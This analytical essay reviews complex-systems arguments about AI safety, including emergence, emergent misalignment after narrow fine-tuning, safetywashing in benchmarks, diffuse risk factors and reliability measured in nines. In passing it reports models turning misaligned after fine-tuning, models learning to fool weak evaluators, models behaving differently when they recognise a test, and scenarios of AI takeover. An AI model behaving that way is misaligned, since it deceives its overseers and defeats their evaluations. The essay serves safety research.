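Gall's law about size is that a large system made by expanding a smaller one does not behave like the smaller one. This is a prediction that experiments can contradict. Hendrycks and Woodside expected bigger networks to have abilities that smaller ones lacked entirely. They worried about deception, which does not help a weak system but might help a more capable one. So someone who has aligned a small model cannot assume that a larger version will be aligned.

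In 2022, the evidence seemed to support the claim that neural networks are complex systems. Jason Wei and colleagues reported that language models acquired some abilities suddenly as they grew, and defined *emergent abilities* as those absent in smaller models, present in larger ones, and impossible to predict by extrapolation. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, give the example of adding three-digit numbers. A model with 6 billion weights got 1% of the sums right and one with 13 billion got 8%, but one with 175 billion got 80%.

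Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that some of these jumps came from the scoring. As Krakauer and colleagues summarise the reply, the improvement becomes gradual if researchers use a measure that gives partial credit. The addition example shows how this can happen. Suppose that each answer has three digits and that the model gets each digit right, independently, with probability *p*. It then gets the whole answer right with probability *p*³. Scores of 1%, 8% and 80% correspond to values of *p* of about 22%, 43% and 93%. The largest model is also nearly four doublings bigger than the middle one, while the middle one is only about one doubling bigger than the smallest. Per doubling, *p* rises somewhat faster at the beginning than at the end, so the sudden leap has gone. (The digits are not really independent, because of carrying, but the effect does not depend on that.)

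This weakens the claim that nobody could have predicted the ability. It weakens the safety worry less, because the harm a model can do often depends on whether it completes an entire task, and the score for entire tasks did rise from almost nothing to 80%. Other researchers have questioned how many abilities turn out to improve gradually under a different measure.

Krakauer and colleagues think both sides misused the word "emergence". In complexity science, they argue, it means that a system has reorganised so that a much shorter description predicts what it does, which need not involve surprise or sudden jumps. For example, engineers can describe flowing water by its pressure and total mass and ignore the molecules. To show emergence in a network, researchers would have to find such a description inside it, and high scores alone do not establish that one exists.

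The best-known candidate for emergence is OthelloGPT, a network trained only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello. It appeared to have formed an internal picture of the board without being given one. But a later study described that picture as a large "bag of heuristics", and there was only weak evidence that the network used it to choose moves. Krakauer and colleagues judge the evidence for emergence in language models provocative but incomplete.

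If the definition given by Krakauer and colleagues is right, it reverses the safety argument. Hendrycks, Woodside and Steinhardt treat emergence as a source of trouble, because new behaviour appears that nobody can trace to the parts. For Krakauer and colleagues, emergence gives people "levers for control and design". The bad case would be a network with no emergent structure, whose behaviour people could describe only in full detail. They quote researchers at Anthropic who found that a faithful account of one model's mechanisms apparently needed an "overwhelmingly large causal graph", even in fairly simple contexts.

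Some findings from small models carry over to large ones once engineers know how to adjust for size. One example is the *learning rate*, which determines how far each training step moves the weights. With the standard way of setting up a network, the best learning rate falls as the network gets wider, so a value tuned on a small model is wrong for a large one, as Gall would expect. Simon and colleagues describe an alternative called the maximal update parameterisation, which rescales the settings by the appropriate power of the width. The best learning rate then stays nearly constant, so developers can find it on a small model and use it on a large one. The theory strictly applies to infinitely wide networks and does not fully explain why the method works so well in practice. Gall's law nevertheless held for the learning rate only until somebody worked out the correction, and nobody has a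 comparable correction for honesty.

### Whether the structure of a network reveals how it will fail

Hendrycks and Woodside thought the "central lesson" of complex-systems theory was that reductionism is not enough, because taking a system apart can distort the parts. They also thought complex systems were too organised for statistics, much of which assumes that the things being counted are independent.

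philgoetz, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, replied that people often say this and that it is wrong. The argument supposes that a reductionist must put the parts back together with linear equations. Scientists in fact handle nonlinear systems with statistics, partial differential equations and iteration, as in models of epidemics and in proofs that the training of a network will converge. The answers may hold only statistically, but outside mathematics and logic nobody gets certainty anyway. The commenter had hoped for an essay on the stability of different AI designs, and complained that Hendrycks and Woodside had themselves broken a nonlinear problem down into bulleted lists of separate considerations.

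The reply succeeds against the general statement. A simple epidemic model divides people into the susceptible, the infected and the recovered, and calculates new infections by multiplying the number of susceptible people by the number of infected people. This multiplication is a nonlinear interaction, and the model can represent it because one short rule covers every meeting between an infected person and a susceptible one. The learned interactions in a trained network involve billions of weights, and nobody knows a short rule for them. In a laboratory, no equation relates a deadline to an engineer's willingness to report a fault.

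Safety engineers tend to argue against reductionism more carefully. DNV, a Norwegian company that certifies ships and industrial equipment, argues in *Reductionism vs Systems approach*, much as Leveson does, that searching for failed components misses the interactions between them. It recommends arranging the system in tiers and analysing each tier, which is also a way of taking a system apart.

The remark about statistics is less convincing now. Simon and colleagues point out that networks are unusually open to study because their designers know the training rule exactly and can record every weight and intermediate result. They argue that the obstacle is complexity, not opacity, and that simple laws already describe, for example, how a model's performance improves with size. But their theory is meant to describe averages and coarse totals, and they prefer accurate predictions of average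 behaviour to guarantees about the worst case. That suits a company deciding how much computing power to buy, but finding out whether a model will ever help a user poison a reservoir requires knowing about rare exceptions.

Gall's law on failure is that the way a complex system will fail "cannot ordinarily be predicted from its structure". Hendrycks and Woodside concluded that nobody will find all of a neural network's possible failures by inspecting its weights or reasoning at a whiteboard, and that researchers discover most failures through experience and testing. This prediction has held up well. Betley and colleagues found that *fine-tuning* a language model (training it further) on a narrow task such as writing insecure code can make it misbehave on unrelated subjects, even though the task gives no obvious hint that this would happen. Researchers call this effect *emergent misalignment*.

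*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B, a language model from Meta, on risky financial data. The model's rate of misaligned answers rose from 0% to 40.7%, and its score on a test of honesty fell from 56.3% to 46.2%.

The same experiment is also evidence that the inside of a network can be informative. Before the harmful fine-tuning, the researchers had extracted a direction for honesty from the model's *activations*, the numbers its units compute while it processes a text. They then pushed the damaged model's activations in that direction. Honesty rose to 79.4% with one version of the method and 74.6% with another, well above the original model. So a trait that involves a great many units can have a simple description, and this one still worked after the fine-tuning. But 24.2% and 20.8% of the answers,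 respectively, were still misaligned, and most of what makes a model safe may have no comparable direction to adjust.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, come closer to contradicting Gall. A fine-tuned model with emergent misalignment answers some questions badly and others acceptably. They recorded the activations that the test questions alone produced in the model before the narrow fine-tuning, and could predict from them how well aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards. They also found that the fine-tuning shifted the activations in similar ways for the training examples and the unrelated test questions, which may partly explain why the misbehaviour spreads.

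This rules out the extreme reading of Gall's law, that the inside of a network holds no information about future failures, but not the reading that Hendrycks and Woodside gave. Zhang and colleagues predicted where a known kind of failure would appear, years after Hendrycks and Woodside wrote and after other researchers had discovered that failure by accident in experiments. They also used activations, which come from running the network on particular questions, so they were observing the network at work rather than inferring its behavior from its weights.

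### Steinhardt's argument about control

Steinhardt accepted that engineers' methods are useful but thought that people were relying on them too much. He argued that when somebody tries to change a complex system, it may resist the change or respond in a way nobody intended. For example, a city builds a highway to relieve congestion, and the road attracts so many drivers that congestion gets worse. A park brings in a predator to control an invasive species, and the predator eats native species. A central bank lowers interest rates to help the economy, and investors take bigger risks until a bubble bursts.

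He doubts that three standard engineering tools will solve this. Reliability helps little if the system adapts to whatever people do reliably. Modularity, the division of a system into separate parts, is hard to maintain. The American constitution separates the branches of government, for example, but each has extended its power over time. Redundancy makes a complex system harder to change, as when a city closes one street and the traffic moves to the next.

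One reader objected that most of the examples show a single attempt at control, while in practice people try, observe and try again. The reader also pointed out that Steinhardt never asks how much worse American government would have been without separate branches. Both objections are fair. Steinhardt openly states that GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, produced the examples. They illustrate the thesis, but nobody selected them in a way that could have turned up evidence against it.

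The experiments on narrow fine-tuning suggest that the thesis's claim about unintended side effects applies to neural networks, but its claim about resistance to control does not. Traffic and bacteria resist control because drivers and bacteria adapt to it, whereas the fine-tuned Llama model changed too readily, and in ways unrelated to finance. Steinhardt himself wrote in 2023, before the 2026 incidents with groups of AI agents, that resistance to change and emergent goals were not yet common in neural networks.

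His proposals are more specific than anything in the 2022 post:

- Make bad behaviour fail sharply from the start. Low doses of an antibiotic let some bacteria survive and evolve resistance. In the same way, a model that begins with careless human evaluators can learn to fool them and improve gradually as the evaluators improve. Developers should begin with good oversight.
- Consider not building some systems at all, as biologists do with certain engineered viruses.
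- Use a variety of models, so that one can act as a check on another that has gone wrong.
- Avoid feedback loops in which a system rapidly improves itself or shifts its goals.
- Build safety in throughout training, because fine-tuning is unlikely to rescue a model that has already turned out misaligned.
- Train models to stop pursuing a goal after a certain point.

The proposal not to build some systems restores the remedy of Perrow's that Hendrycks and Mazeika left out. The proposal to build safety in early is reasonable, but emergent misalignment shows that later training can undo a good start. The Llama model gave no misaligned answers before its narrow fine-tuning but gave some afterwards. Steinhardt acknowledges that variety has a drawback, since competition among many AI systems may produce worse behaviour overall than any of them would show alone.

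### Laboratories and the research field

Hardly anyone would dispute that laboratories are complex systems. A company with researchers, managers, investors and rivals fits the description far better than a neural network does, because its parts are people who adapt. But the label adds least for laboratories, because Leveson's model already covers organisations. An investigator using that model looks for a missing constraint or a broken feedback channel, which is more useful than knowing that the laboratory has interacting parts.

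In *Complex systems research as a field (and its relevance to AI Alignment)*, a dialogue that Nora Ammann (2023) published on the forum LessWrong, the participants discussed whether the wider vocabulary is worth having. One strongly suspected that this kind of thinking "is usually a trap". The defence was that complex-systems researchers define their field by its methods, which they apply to anything from organisms to cities, and that they are better than a naive reductionist at seeing how an agent and its environment affect each other. The reductionist holds the environment fixed to see which internal differences matter. In AI, that would mean testing a model on a fixed list of questions and missing what happens once users adapt to it. This is a good argument for studying models in use, but it does not require Gall's laws.

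The claim is hardest to test for the research field, because nobody can rerun the field's history. philgoetz doubted that anyone could apply nonlinear methods to a community of researchers, and the closest example philgoetz could think of was models of the COVID-19 epidemic. Hendrycks and Woodside mostly offer advice, such as spreading effort over many lines of research. They also cite Gall's law that people discover the crucial variables by accident, and infer that tinkering will do more for safety than treating advanced AI as a mathematical object. The history of the field supports them so far. Even Simon and colleagues, who argue for a mathematical theory, concede that people found most of today's training methods by trial and error.

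Gall's law that inner goals come first fits the research field rather well, though it was only a loose analogy for networks. Hendrycks and Woodside warned that newcomers who cared less about catastrophe could drift towards proxy goals that no longer had much to do with the original risk, and that the drift could spread to researchers who had started out worried about it. A safety benchmark is a subgoal of this kind. Hendrycks and Woodside argued that funders and researchers who do care about catastrophe must therefore stay involved and keep checking that the work remains relevant, so the outcome depends on a small number of people being reliable.

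## Diffuse hazards and how a research paper was asked to account for them

People in the AI safety community often asked researchers how a proposed project would directly reduce existential risk. Hendrycks and Woodside called the question well-intentioned but thought it ruled out useful work, because it favours projects with a short, simple path from the result to a safer system. Hendrycks and Mazeika objected that the question assumes the old root-cause model of accidents. If accidents come from many interacting conditions, research that improves one condition can make them less likely, even if nobody can say which ones it will prevent.

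Hendrycks and Woodside gave everyday examples. Smoking does not guarantee cancer, and a smoker who gets cancer may have got it from something else, yet not smoking is a good way to avoid cancer. Fewer children die in richer countries. One can't always credit a particular child's survival to the country's wealth, but making a country richer is still a good way to save children.

Both examples show that a cause can have a large effect overall even when nobody can trace it in a single case, but not how to recognise such a cause in advance. Doctors know that smoking is harmful because researchers compared many smokers with non-smokers. Hendrycks and Woodside admitted that nobody can do this for existential catastrophes, since the first one would also be the last. They proposed relying on factors that had repeatedly helped in similar settings, so their case depends on how closely AI resembles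 the industries where those factors helped.

### How an indirect factor works

Hendrycks and Mazeika call these indirect causes diffuse or contributing factors. Their list includes:

- pressure from competitors and deadlines, which leads teams to cut corners;
- the size of the safety team, its budget and its share of computing power;
- alarm fatigue, in which operators who have seen too many false alarms ignore a real one;
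- cuts to inspection and preventive maintenance;
- the cost of safety features;
- rules, regulations and social pressure;
- the incentives of the research field, the prudence of leaders, and safety culture.

Alarm fatigue shows why a direct test of usefulness can mislead. Suppose an AI agent takes 10,000 actions a day and one of them is dangerous. A monitor always catches the dangerous action but also flags 1% of the harmless ones, so its operators receive about 100 false alarms a day and one real one. They will soon stop looking carefully. A researcher who cuts the false alarms to ten a day makes it much more likely that a person will act on the real one, even though the monitor catches nothing new.

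The expense of a safety feature and its effect on performance matter in a similar way. *Adversarial training* makes an image classifier harder to fool by training it on images that an attacker has altered. As Hendrycks and Mazeika described it in 2022, the method made training considerably more expensive and reduced accuracy on ordinary images, and most classifiers in real use did without it. A researcher who made the method cheaper might have brought it into wider use without inventing any new protection.

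A company is more likely to skip an expensive safeguard if its rivals are skipping it too. Hendrycks and Mazeika concluded that a method that sacrifices a lot of usefulness is probably not viable unless firm regulations require it. Cheaper safeguards and stricter rules can therefore partly replace each other, so a project's value depends on which of them already exists.

### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

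To relate research to risk, Hendrycks and Mazeika borrowed a formula from general risk analysis:

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability

*Hazard* here means how severe and common a source of danger is. *Exposure* is how much people or things come into contact with it, and *vulnerability* is how easily it damages them. The "×" indicates only that the terms interact, not literal multiplication. A chemical company can reduce the hazard by using less dangerous chemicals, the exposure by building its plant far from towns, and the vulnerability by giving its workers protective clothing.

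Hendrycks and Mazeika matched their four research areas to these terms. The table adds the gas alarm and the plant-wide rules to their example.

| Research area | Term it reduces | Counterpart at the plant |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Vulnerability | Protective clothing |
| Monitoring | Exposure | A gas alarm that sends workers outside |
| Alignment | Hazard | Less dangerous chemicals |
| Systemic safety | All three | Rules on storage, location and equipment |

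The formula works best for what Hendrycks and Mazeika call *inherent hazards*, which come from the system itself, such as poisonous chemicals. It is a poor fit for what they call *systemic hazards*, such as bad management. Distance and protective clothing don't protect workers from bad management, which affects how much poison the plant stores, who works near it and whether the clothing is in good repair. Hendrycks and Mazeika partly concede this when they let systemic safety act on all three terms.

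Leveson's narrower definition avoids the difficulty, although Hendrycks and Mazeika cite her book for theirs. Under her definition, the hazard at the plant would be poisonous gas outside its tank, and bad management would be one possible cause of its escape.

Hendrycks and Mazeika then extended the formula by dividing the risk by the *ability to cope*, meaning the ability to recover from an accident. They reasoned that people might be unable to recover after losing control of a very capable AI system, and that existential catastrophes are permanent by definition, so the risk is "limitlessly great".

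This extension makes the formula useless for choosing between safety measures. Suppose one measure halves the hazard and another reduces it by 1%. If the ability to cope is zero, the risk is infinite before and after either measure, so the two look equally good. It is also odd to get infinity from a formula whose symbols are not supposed to stand for arithmetic. The practical remedy is to leave out the last term and ask how much each measure lowers the probability of catastrophe, as Hendrycks and Mazeika do when they count reliability in nines.

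In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks, the standard tests that researchers use to compare models. Of these, 79% relied mainly or wholly on the share of answers that passed or failed, and only 36 benchmarks distinguished between more and less severe harm. Yu and colleagues suggested multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model does not refuse by how common such requests are in real conversations. Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, refused similar shares of requests about self-harm (97.8%) and hateful or toxic requests (95.1%). But by this calculation, in every 100,000 queries it would answer roughly one harmful request about self-harm and seven hateful or toxic ones.

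Their results for violence and sexual content contain a mistake, since they match the formula only if one swaps the two categories' frequencies. The method still leaves out severity. But it shows that the 2022 formula would need an estimate with a stated source for each term before anyone could use it to set priorities.

### One technique under every heading

Hendrycks and Mazeika used anomaly detection as the running example for their concepts. An anomaly detector flags inputs or behaviour that are unusual for the system, so that a person can check them or the system can switch to a cautious routine. In their account, it reveals unknown kinds of failure, reduces operators' exposure to hazards and adds another layer of defence. A better detector also affects several diffuse factors, because it raises fewer false alarms, automates some problem reporting and makes inspection cheaper.

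They claimed longer-term benefits as well. The task gives researchers something to measure, and work on it began early. Governments would have a simple, tested method to require if a crisis made them want rules for AI. In the far future, a detector might spot a rogue AI system well before it does harm, or scan hospital records for new biological dangers.

Nearly all of these benefits depend on the detector being accurate and on somebody using it. A poor detector would cause alarm fatigue rather than relieve it. Hendrycks and Mazeika acknowledged that a government could use detectors to entrench totalitarian rule, and that training a model on labelled examples may work better for known dangers.

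Anomaly detection has not become a standard part of safety testing. Yu and colleagues found that 170 of their 210 benchmarks tested only for risks the designers had specified beforehand, and that work on detecting unfamiliar inputs rarely carried over into safety evaluation. Developers may still use anomaly detectors, since a company can run one without publishing a benchmark, but the findings suggest that building the tool early was not enough to make it part of how the field judges safety.

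### The X-Risk Sheet

Hendrycks and Mazeika's form turns these ideas into fifteen items, seven with written answers and eight with boxes to tick. Authors first explain how their work is meant to reduce existential risk. They then name the hazards it affects directly and, in a separate answer, the diffuse factors it affects. They also describe a future scenario in which the research could prevent a sudden, large-scale loss of life or, failing that, be highly beneficial.

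Four of the boxes concern whether the result is likely to matter later. Authors tick them if the findings are fragile, if no practical system could do the task much better than people, if the approach depends on human reliability, or if it makes a system much less useful. The other four concern general ability, such as whether the work helps with reasoning, planning or efficiency. Authors must also describe how their own work could bring dangerous AI closer. A tick counts against a project, but according to the form, no single answer settles its value.

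Hendrycks and Mazeika filled in the form for five existing papers. On the sheet for adversarial training, they ticked the box for a loss of usefulness and mentioned that related research had improved the performance of language models. For Jiminy Cricket, a set of text adventure games in which annotators had marked actions as moral or immoral, they admitted that the researchers had sped up a popular software library to run their experiments, which helped capabilities research a little. For a mathematical paper about power-seeking agents, they answered the question about possible harm with "N/A".

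All five sample sheets cover papers that Hendrycks and Mazeika introduced as reducing risk, including two they had co-written. The samples would be more informative if one covered a project that does nothing for safety or makes it worse. The form can prompt authors to think, but it has no score and no outside reviewer to identify authors who overrate their own work.

### Improving safety without improving everything else

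Several of the boxes check for capabilities externalities, which are side effects on general ability. Hendrycks and Mazeika explained the problem with three imaginary models on a graph of general capability against a measure of safety. Model A is the starting point. Model B is safer than A and equally capable, while Model C is both safer and more capable than A. A researcher who reports only the safety measure could present B and C as equally good, but only B clearly improves safety, because C's greater ability might also help it, or somebody misusing it, to do harm.

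Ordinary progress often resembles C. For example, pretraining, in which a model learns from a large body of general data before its main task, makes models both more accurate and more robust. Hendrycks and Mazeika therefore asked researchers to measure both how much a method advances its safety goal and how much it changes some indicator of general ability, such as accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

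Hendrycks and Woodside's own ImageNet comparison supports the idea. More accurate classifiers tended to detect anomalies better, but some methods improved detection without much change in accuracy. They estimated from the trend that even a perfectly accurate classifier would reach only about 88% on a measure where guessing scores 50% and perfect detection scores 100%. That figure is rough because it comes from extending a line beyond the data, but if it is approximately right, accuracy alone would not solve the problem.

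The most contentious application was to training language models on people's preferences between answers, which established safety teams regarded as alignment work. Hendrycks and Mazeika pointed out that users prefer smarter models, so training on their preferences in summarising, answering questions and writing code can amount to making the model smarter. They recommended modelling more lasting human values instead, such as friendship, knowledge and pleasure. They similarly divided truthfulness into accuracy, calibration (having the right degree of confidence) and honesty, and advised safety researchers to leave accuracy to others.

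Some researchers say they must advance capabilities to study the dangers of advanced systems. Hendrycks and Mazeika, who answered this and two other objections, replied that many safety problems need no such advance, and that safety researchers can rely on the rest of the field to provide it. This reply slightly weakens their own rule, because if the rest of the field will make the advance anyway, a safety team that contributes to it changes less than the rule suggests.

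A second group argues that a team with good motives should race to build powerful AI before anyone else does. Hendrycks and Mazeika strongly doubted that any team could reliably keep a large lead, and thought that extra safety research might be a better use of the money even if one could. The third objection is that safety work creates false confidence and leads companies to release models sooner. Hendrycks and Mazeika accepted this as a future danger but noted that many companies still had no safety research team at all. Accident research is a reason to give the objection more weight than they did, since the spare seal on Challenger helped persuade managers to launch.

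*Considerations for trading off capabilities and safety impacts of AI research*, a project proposal on GreaterWrong, raised a more basic difficulty. Its author knew of no thorough and systematic attempt to work out when a gain in safety justifies a gain in capability, and suspected that researchers' views reflected a wish to continue their existing work. The two measurements that Hendrycks and Mazeika asked for show what a method does to one model, but not how much extra safety makes up for a given amount of extra capability, so two honest researchers could disagree about whether to publish the same model C.

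### The test of 2024

Two years later, Hendrycks and Mazeika joined a larger group that tested how far safety benchmarks measure anything besides general ability, in *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024). The group took the scores of 26 chat models on tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and used principal component analysis to find the single weighted combination of scores along which the models differed most. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation, and each model's value on it became its capabilities score. The group then ranked the models by capabilities score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means the order is identical, 0 means there is no overall relation, and −1 means the order is reversed.

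| Benchmark | A high score means that the model | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | understands long texts (used in research on supervising advanced AI) | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | recognises moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | gives answers that people would prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | treats groups alike in decisions | 0.33 |
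| Tree of Attacks | resists attack prompts written by another model | −0.43 |
| MACHIAVELLI | behaves well in story games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | doesn't simply repeat the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 0.675 with one another. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks largely tracked general ability or the computing power used in training. A company could build a bigger model and present its higher scores on these benchmarks as progress on safety, which the researchers called *safetywashing*.

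The results support the 2022 warning about preferences, because MT-Bench behaves much like a capability test. They give less support to the alternative Hendrycks had recommended, teaching models human values, which he favored partly because it seemed less likely to increase general ability. ETHICS, whose creation he had led, had a slightly higher correlation with capability than MT-Bench did. Ren and colleagues suggest that ETHICS tests moral knowledge, which more capable models have more of, while MACHIAVELLI and the sycophancy test measure how a model behaves. They caution against trusting even this distinction without measurements.

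The choice of metric can matter a great deal, as calibration shows. The *Brier score* measures the squared gap between the probabilities a model states and the actual outcomes. It is the sum of the calibration error and a term that averages *a*(1 − *a*), where *a* is the model's accuracy at a given level of confidence. This term is 0.24 at an accuracy of 60% and 0.09 at 90%. A lower Brier score is better, so a more accurate model gets a better score even if its confidence is no more trustworthy. Among the language models, accuracy had a correlation of 0.955 with the Brier score and 0.20 with a measure of calibration error alone.

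The study compares finished models, whereas the 2022 rule is about research methods. A training method might improve one model's TruthfulQA score without making it more capable, and a comparison between models would not reveal this. Ren and colleagues respond that researchers may promise to hold the model constant but tend to stop doing so once a metric becomes popular. They cite one relevant case, research on corrupted images, where later work moved from metrics that controlled for general ability to metrics that did not.

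A high correlation can also be good news. If bigger models will become truthful anyway, safety researchers can work on something else, as Ren and colleagues recommend. Their study did not cover anomaly detection because it had no established benchmark, so the favourite example of 2022 still relies on the earlier ImageNet comparison.

### What later measurements added

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) repeats the finding that safety scores are strongly correlated with capability scores. Studies of AI agents, which use tools and carry out tasks in several steps, found a less regular pattern. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran four agent-safety benchmarks on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. One of them, R-Judge, tests whether a model can tell if a record of an agent's actions is safe. Balanced accuracy, which counts safe and unsafe records equally,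 correlated at 0.71 with scores on a test of general knowledge. The share of safe records that a model recognised as safe correlated at only 0.16 with those scores, down from 0.85 when only the first nine models had been tested.

R-Judge's headline score can rank a program that always answers "unsafe" above a model that has some ability to tell safe records from unsafe ones. The score is F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of a model's "unsafe" verdicts that are right) and recall (the share of unsafe records that it finds). Since 52.7% of the records are unsafe, the program gets a precision of 0.527 and a recall of 1, for an F1 score of 2 × 0.527 / 1.527, or 0.69. Five of the 21 models with usable answers scored lower, though all five could distinguish safe from unsafe records to some extent.

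AgentHarm, another of the four benchmarks, measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, had the safest score of the 18 models that completed the three main tests. Ren and colleagues had worried that ability could be mistaken for safety, but inability can also be mistaken for it here, because the official score does not depend on whether the model refused. An agent that tries to do harm and fails can therefore look as safe as one that declines.

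*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) and *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) both looked across many such tests. The first reports preliminary evidence from several benchmarks that more capable models are easier to attack or misbehave more on their own. The second finds that capability and safety only partly improve together, and that training aimed specifically at safe behaviour reduced agents' vulnerability by more than general progress would predict. Hendrycks and Mazeika had hoped for this last kind of improvement in model B.

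These findings support the 2022 instruction to measure both safety and capability, but they also show that it is hard to follow. An author who fills in an X-Risk Sheet can report real measurements of both and still choose the safety metric that makes the method look best.

### Harm that builds up slowly

Some hazards that Hendrycks and Mazeika listed have no single moment of failure. In *enfeeblement*, organisations hand more and more work to AI to keep up with rivals, until people have little reason to learn skills and little control over what happens. In *eroded epistemics*, personalised disinformation and highly persuasive AI weaken a society's ability to reason together. In *value lock-in*, powerful AI makes one group's values permanent by enforcing them.

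Two works from 2025 analysed this kind of risk further. Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts a decisive catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by an AI system, with an accumulative one, in which smaller harms weaken economic and political institutions until a further shock brings them down. The accumulative kind resembles Leveson's account of a control structure that decays until almost any disturbance can cause an accident. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that governments and companies serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers and customers. If AI replaces people in those roles, institutions may stop serving human interests even if no AI system plans a takeover. Both works argue mainly from mechanisms and scenarios, so they explain how the danger could arise but do not establish how likely it is.

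If they are right, the demand for a short causal path is even less reasonable than Hendrycks and Woodside claimed, because the catastrophe would consist of diffuse changes. The extended risk formula also makes more sense. A society slowly losing its ability to cope still has some left, so the risk is not yet infinite, and a measure that preserves that ability has value. But the X-Risk Sheet's question about a sudden loss of life comes first, so researchers studying slow decline have to justify their work under the alternative question about being "highly beneficial".

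### When every project can claim a benefit

The problem with relaxing the demand for a direct path is that almost any work in AI has some indirect connection with safety. Faster software lets safety researchers run more experiments, and a better language model might help officials make wiser decisions. The 2022 list of diffuse factors is so long that nearly every researcher could find one to cite on the form.

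Hendrycks and Woodside saw part of this danger. They wrote that researchers still need to understand the causal link between their work and the risk, even if it is indirect, and that complicated interactions don't justify funding work unconnected with the problem. Their warning that the field could drift towards irrelevant goals is hard to reconcile with a form on which authors judge their own work. Ren and colleagues later described how this drift can happen: work from a famous safety team gets labelled as safety research by association, companies want good publicity, and applicants adapt their proposals to what grant-makers like.

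Even sincere authors may not know whether their work brings the indirect benefits they expect. The sample sheet for Jiminy Cricket, for instance, lists test requirements and standards among the factors that the games would influence. In *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026), people who had built safety benchmarks hoped that others would use them to measure progress, compare models and hold developers to account. They often got no feedback and were unsure whether anyone used the benchmarks in these ways or at all.

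The objection is therefore a good reason to ask more of diffuse claims, but not to require a short causal path again, since that would exclude the work on false alarms and cheaper safeguards. Both kinds of work offer an intermediate result that outsiders can check, which many diffuse claims lack. A researcher who says a new method will make adversarial training affordable can report what the method costs, and a few years later anyone can check whether it is used to train deployed image classifiers.

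## Reducing risk step by step instead of looking for one solution

Hendrycks and Mazeika thought that research could only reduce AI risk partially, because attackers, rare events and dangers that nobody has thought of make zero risk impossible in any real system. They therefore asked how much safer each step makes a system, and measured the steps in *nines of reliability*. A step might be more efficient adversarial training or a monitor with fewer false alarms, either of which leaves most of the risk from AI in place. Such results look poor to anyone hoping for a single dependable technique, an outlook that Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, call the "unitary model" of AI safety.

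### Counting nines

If something succeeds with probability *p*, its number of nines is

*k* = −log₁₀(1 − *p*)

A success rate of 90% is one nine, 99% is two and 99.99% is four. The number can be fractional, so 95% is about 1.3 nines. Each added nine divides the chance of failure by ten. The scale is useful near 100%, where large differences in failure rate look small as percentages. A system with a 99% success rate fails a hundred times as often as one with a 99.99% success rate, though the two rates are less than one percentage point apart.

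Hendrycks and Mazeika used the scale to argue that safety work remains valuable however safe a system already is. They wrote that people in many settings accept the remaining risk once reliability is high enough, but that existential risk is different because a permanent catastrophe cannot be tolerated even once. They acknowledged that they were simplifying when they assumed that existential catastrophes occur at a constant average rate (a Poisson process). One more nine cuts that rate about tenfold, so civilisation would last about ten times longer on average. They concluded that added nines do not have steeply diminishing returns.

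The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion depends on the danger recurring. If humanity faces it only once, perhaps when somebody first builds a system that can outwit everyone trying to control it, each tenfold reduction removes much less risk than the one before. Going from 10% to 1% removes nine percentage points, going from 1% to 0.1% removes 0.9, and the next tenfold reduction removes 0.09.

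| Chance of catastrophe per century | Chance of surviving one century | Chance of surviving 100 centuries | Average survival time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 0.003% | 10 centuries |
| 1% | 99% | 37% | 100 centuries |
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 90% | 1,000 centuries |
| 0.01% | 99.99% | 99% | 10,000 centuries |

The third nine adds the most to the chance of surviving a hundred centuries, and the fourth adds much less. Only the average survival time keeps growing tenfold with each nine. By that measure, later nines count for more, because a century in the distant future has the same weight as the next one. The second nine adds 90 centuries and the third adds 900.

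The calculation also applies to all existential risks together, not just AI. Suppose that war and disease add a separate 1% risk per century. Cutting the risk from AI from 10% to 1% would then raise the average survival time from about 9 centuries to 50. Cutting it to 0.1% would raise the average to 91 centuries, but cutting it to 0.01% would raise it only to 99, because war and disease would by then make up almost all the remaining risk. At that point, someone who wants civilisation to last longer would do better to work on pandemics.

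If the danger returns with every new model or every day of use, repeated trials are a better model of AI risk than a single test. Measured reliability then depends heavily on the unit counted. An agent that is 99.99% likely to perform each action safely (four nines) and takes 10,000 independent actions a day has only a 37% chance of getting through a day without a failure, or about a fifth of a nine.

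Nines are also hard to measure. Claiming three nines with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 independent trials without a failure, and claiming four takes about 30,000. Nobody can run such trials for an existential catastrophe, and even for ordinary failures a test may not resemble real use. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence for policymakers, models increasingly identify some tasks as tests and behave differently in them.

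The survey also found that AI companies' published safety frameworks typically set no explicit numerical limit on risk, unlike risk management in aviation or nuclear power. Two companies, xAI and Magic, do set numbers, but for scores on tests of dangerous abilities, which measure what a model could do rather than how likely a catastrophe is. Nobody can yet report how many nines a leading model has, so for AI they are mostly a way of reasoning about progress.

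### Principles of safe design

Hendrycks and Mazeika also listed seven design principles that safety-critical industries have in common. An AI agent that pays a company's suppliers can illustrate them:

- *Redundancy*: two programs check every account number.
- *Defence in depth*: the developer trains the agent to refuse suspicious requests, the company filters incoming invoices, and the bank runs its own fraud check.
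- *Least privilege*: the agent has only the permissions its task requires. It can pay suppliers but cannot change their bank details.
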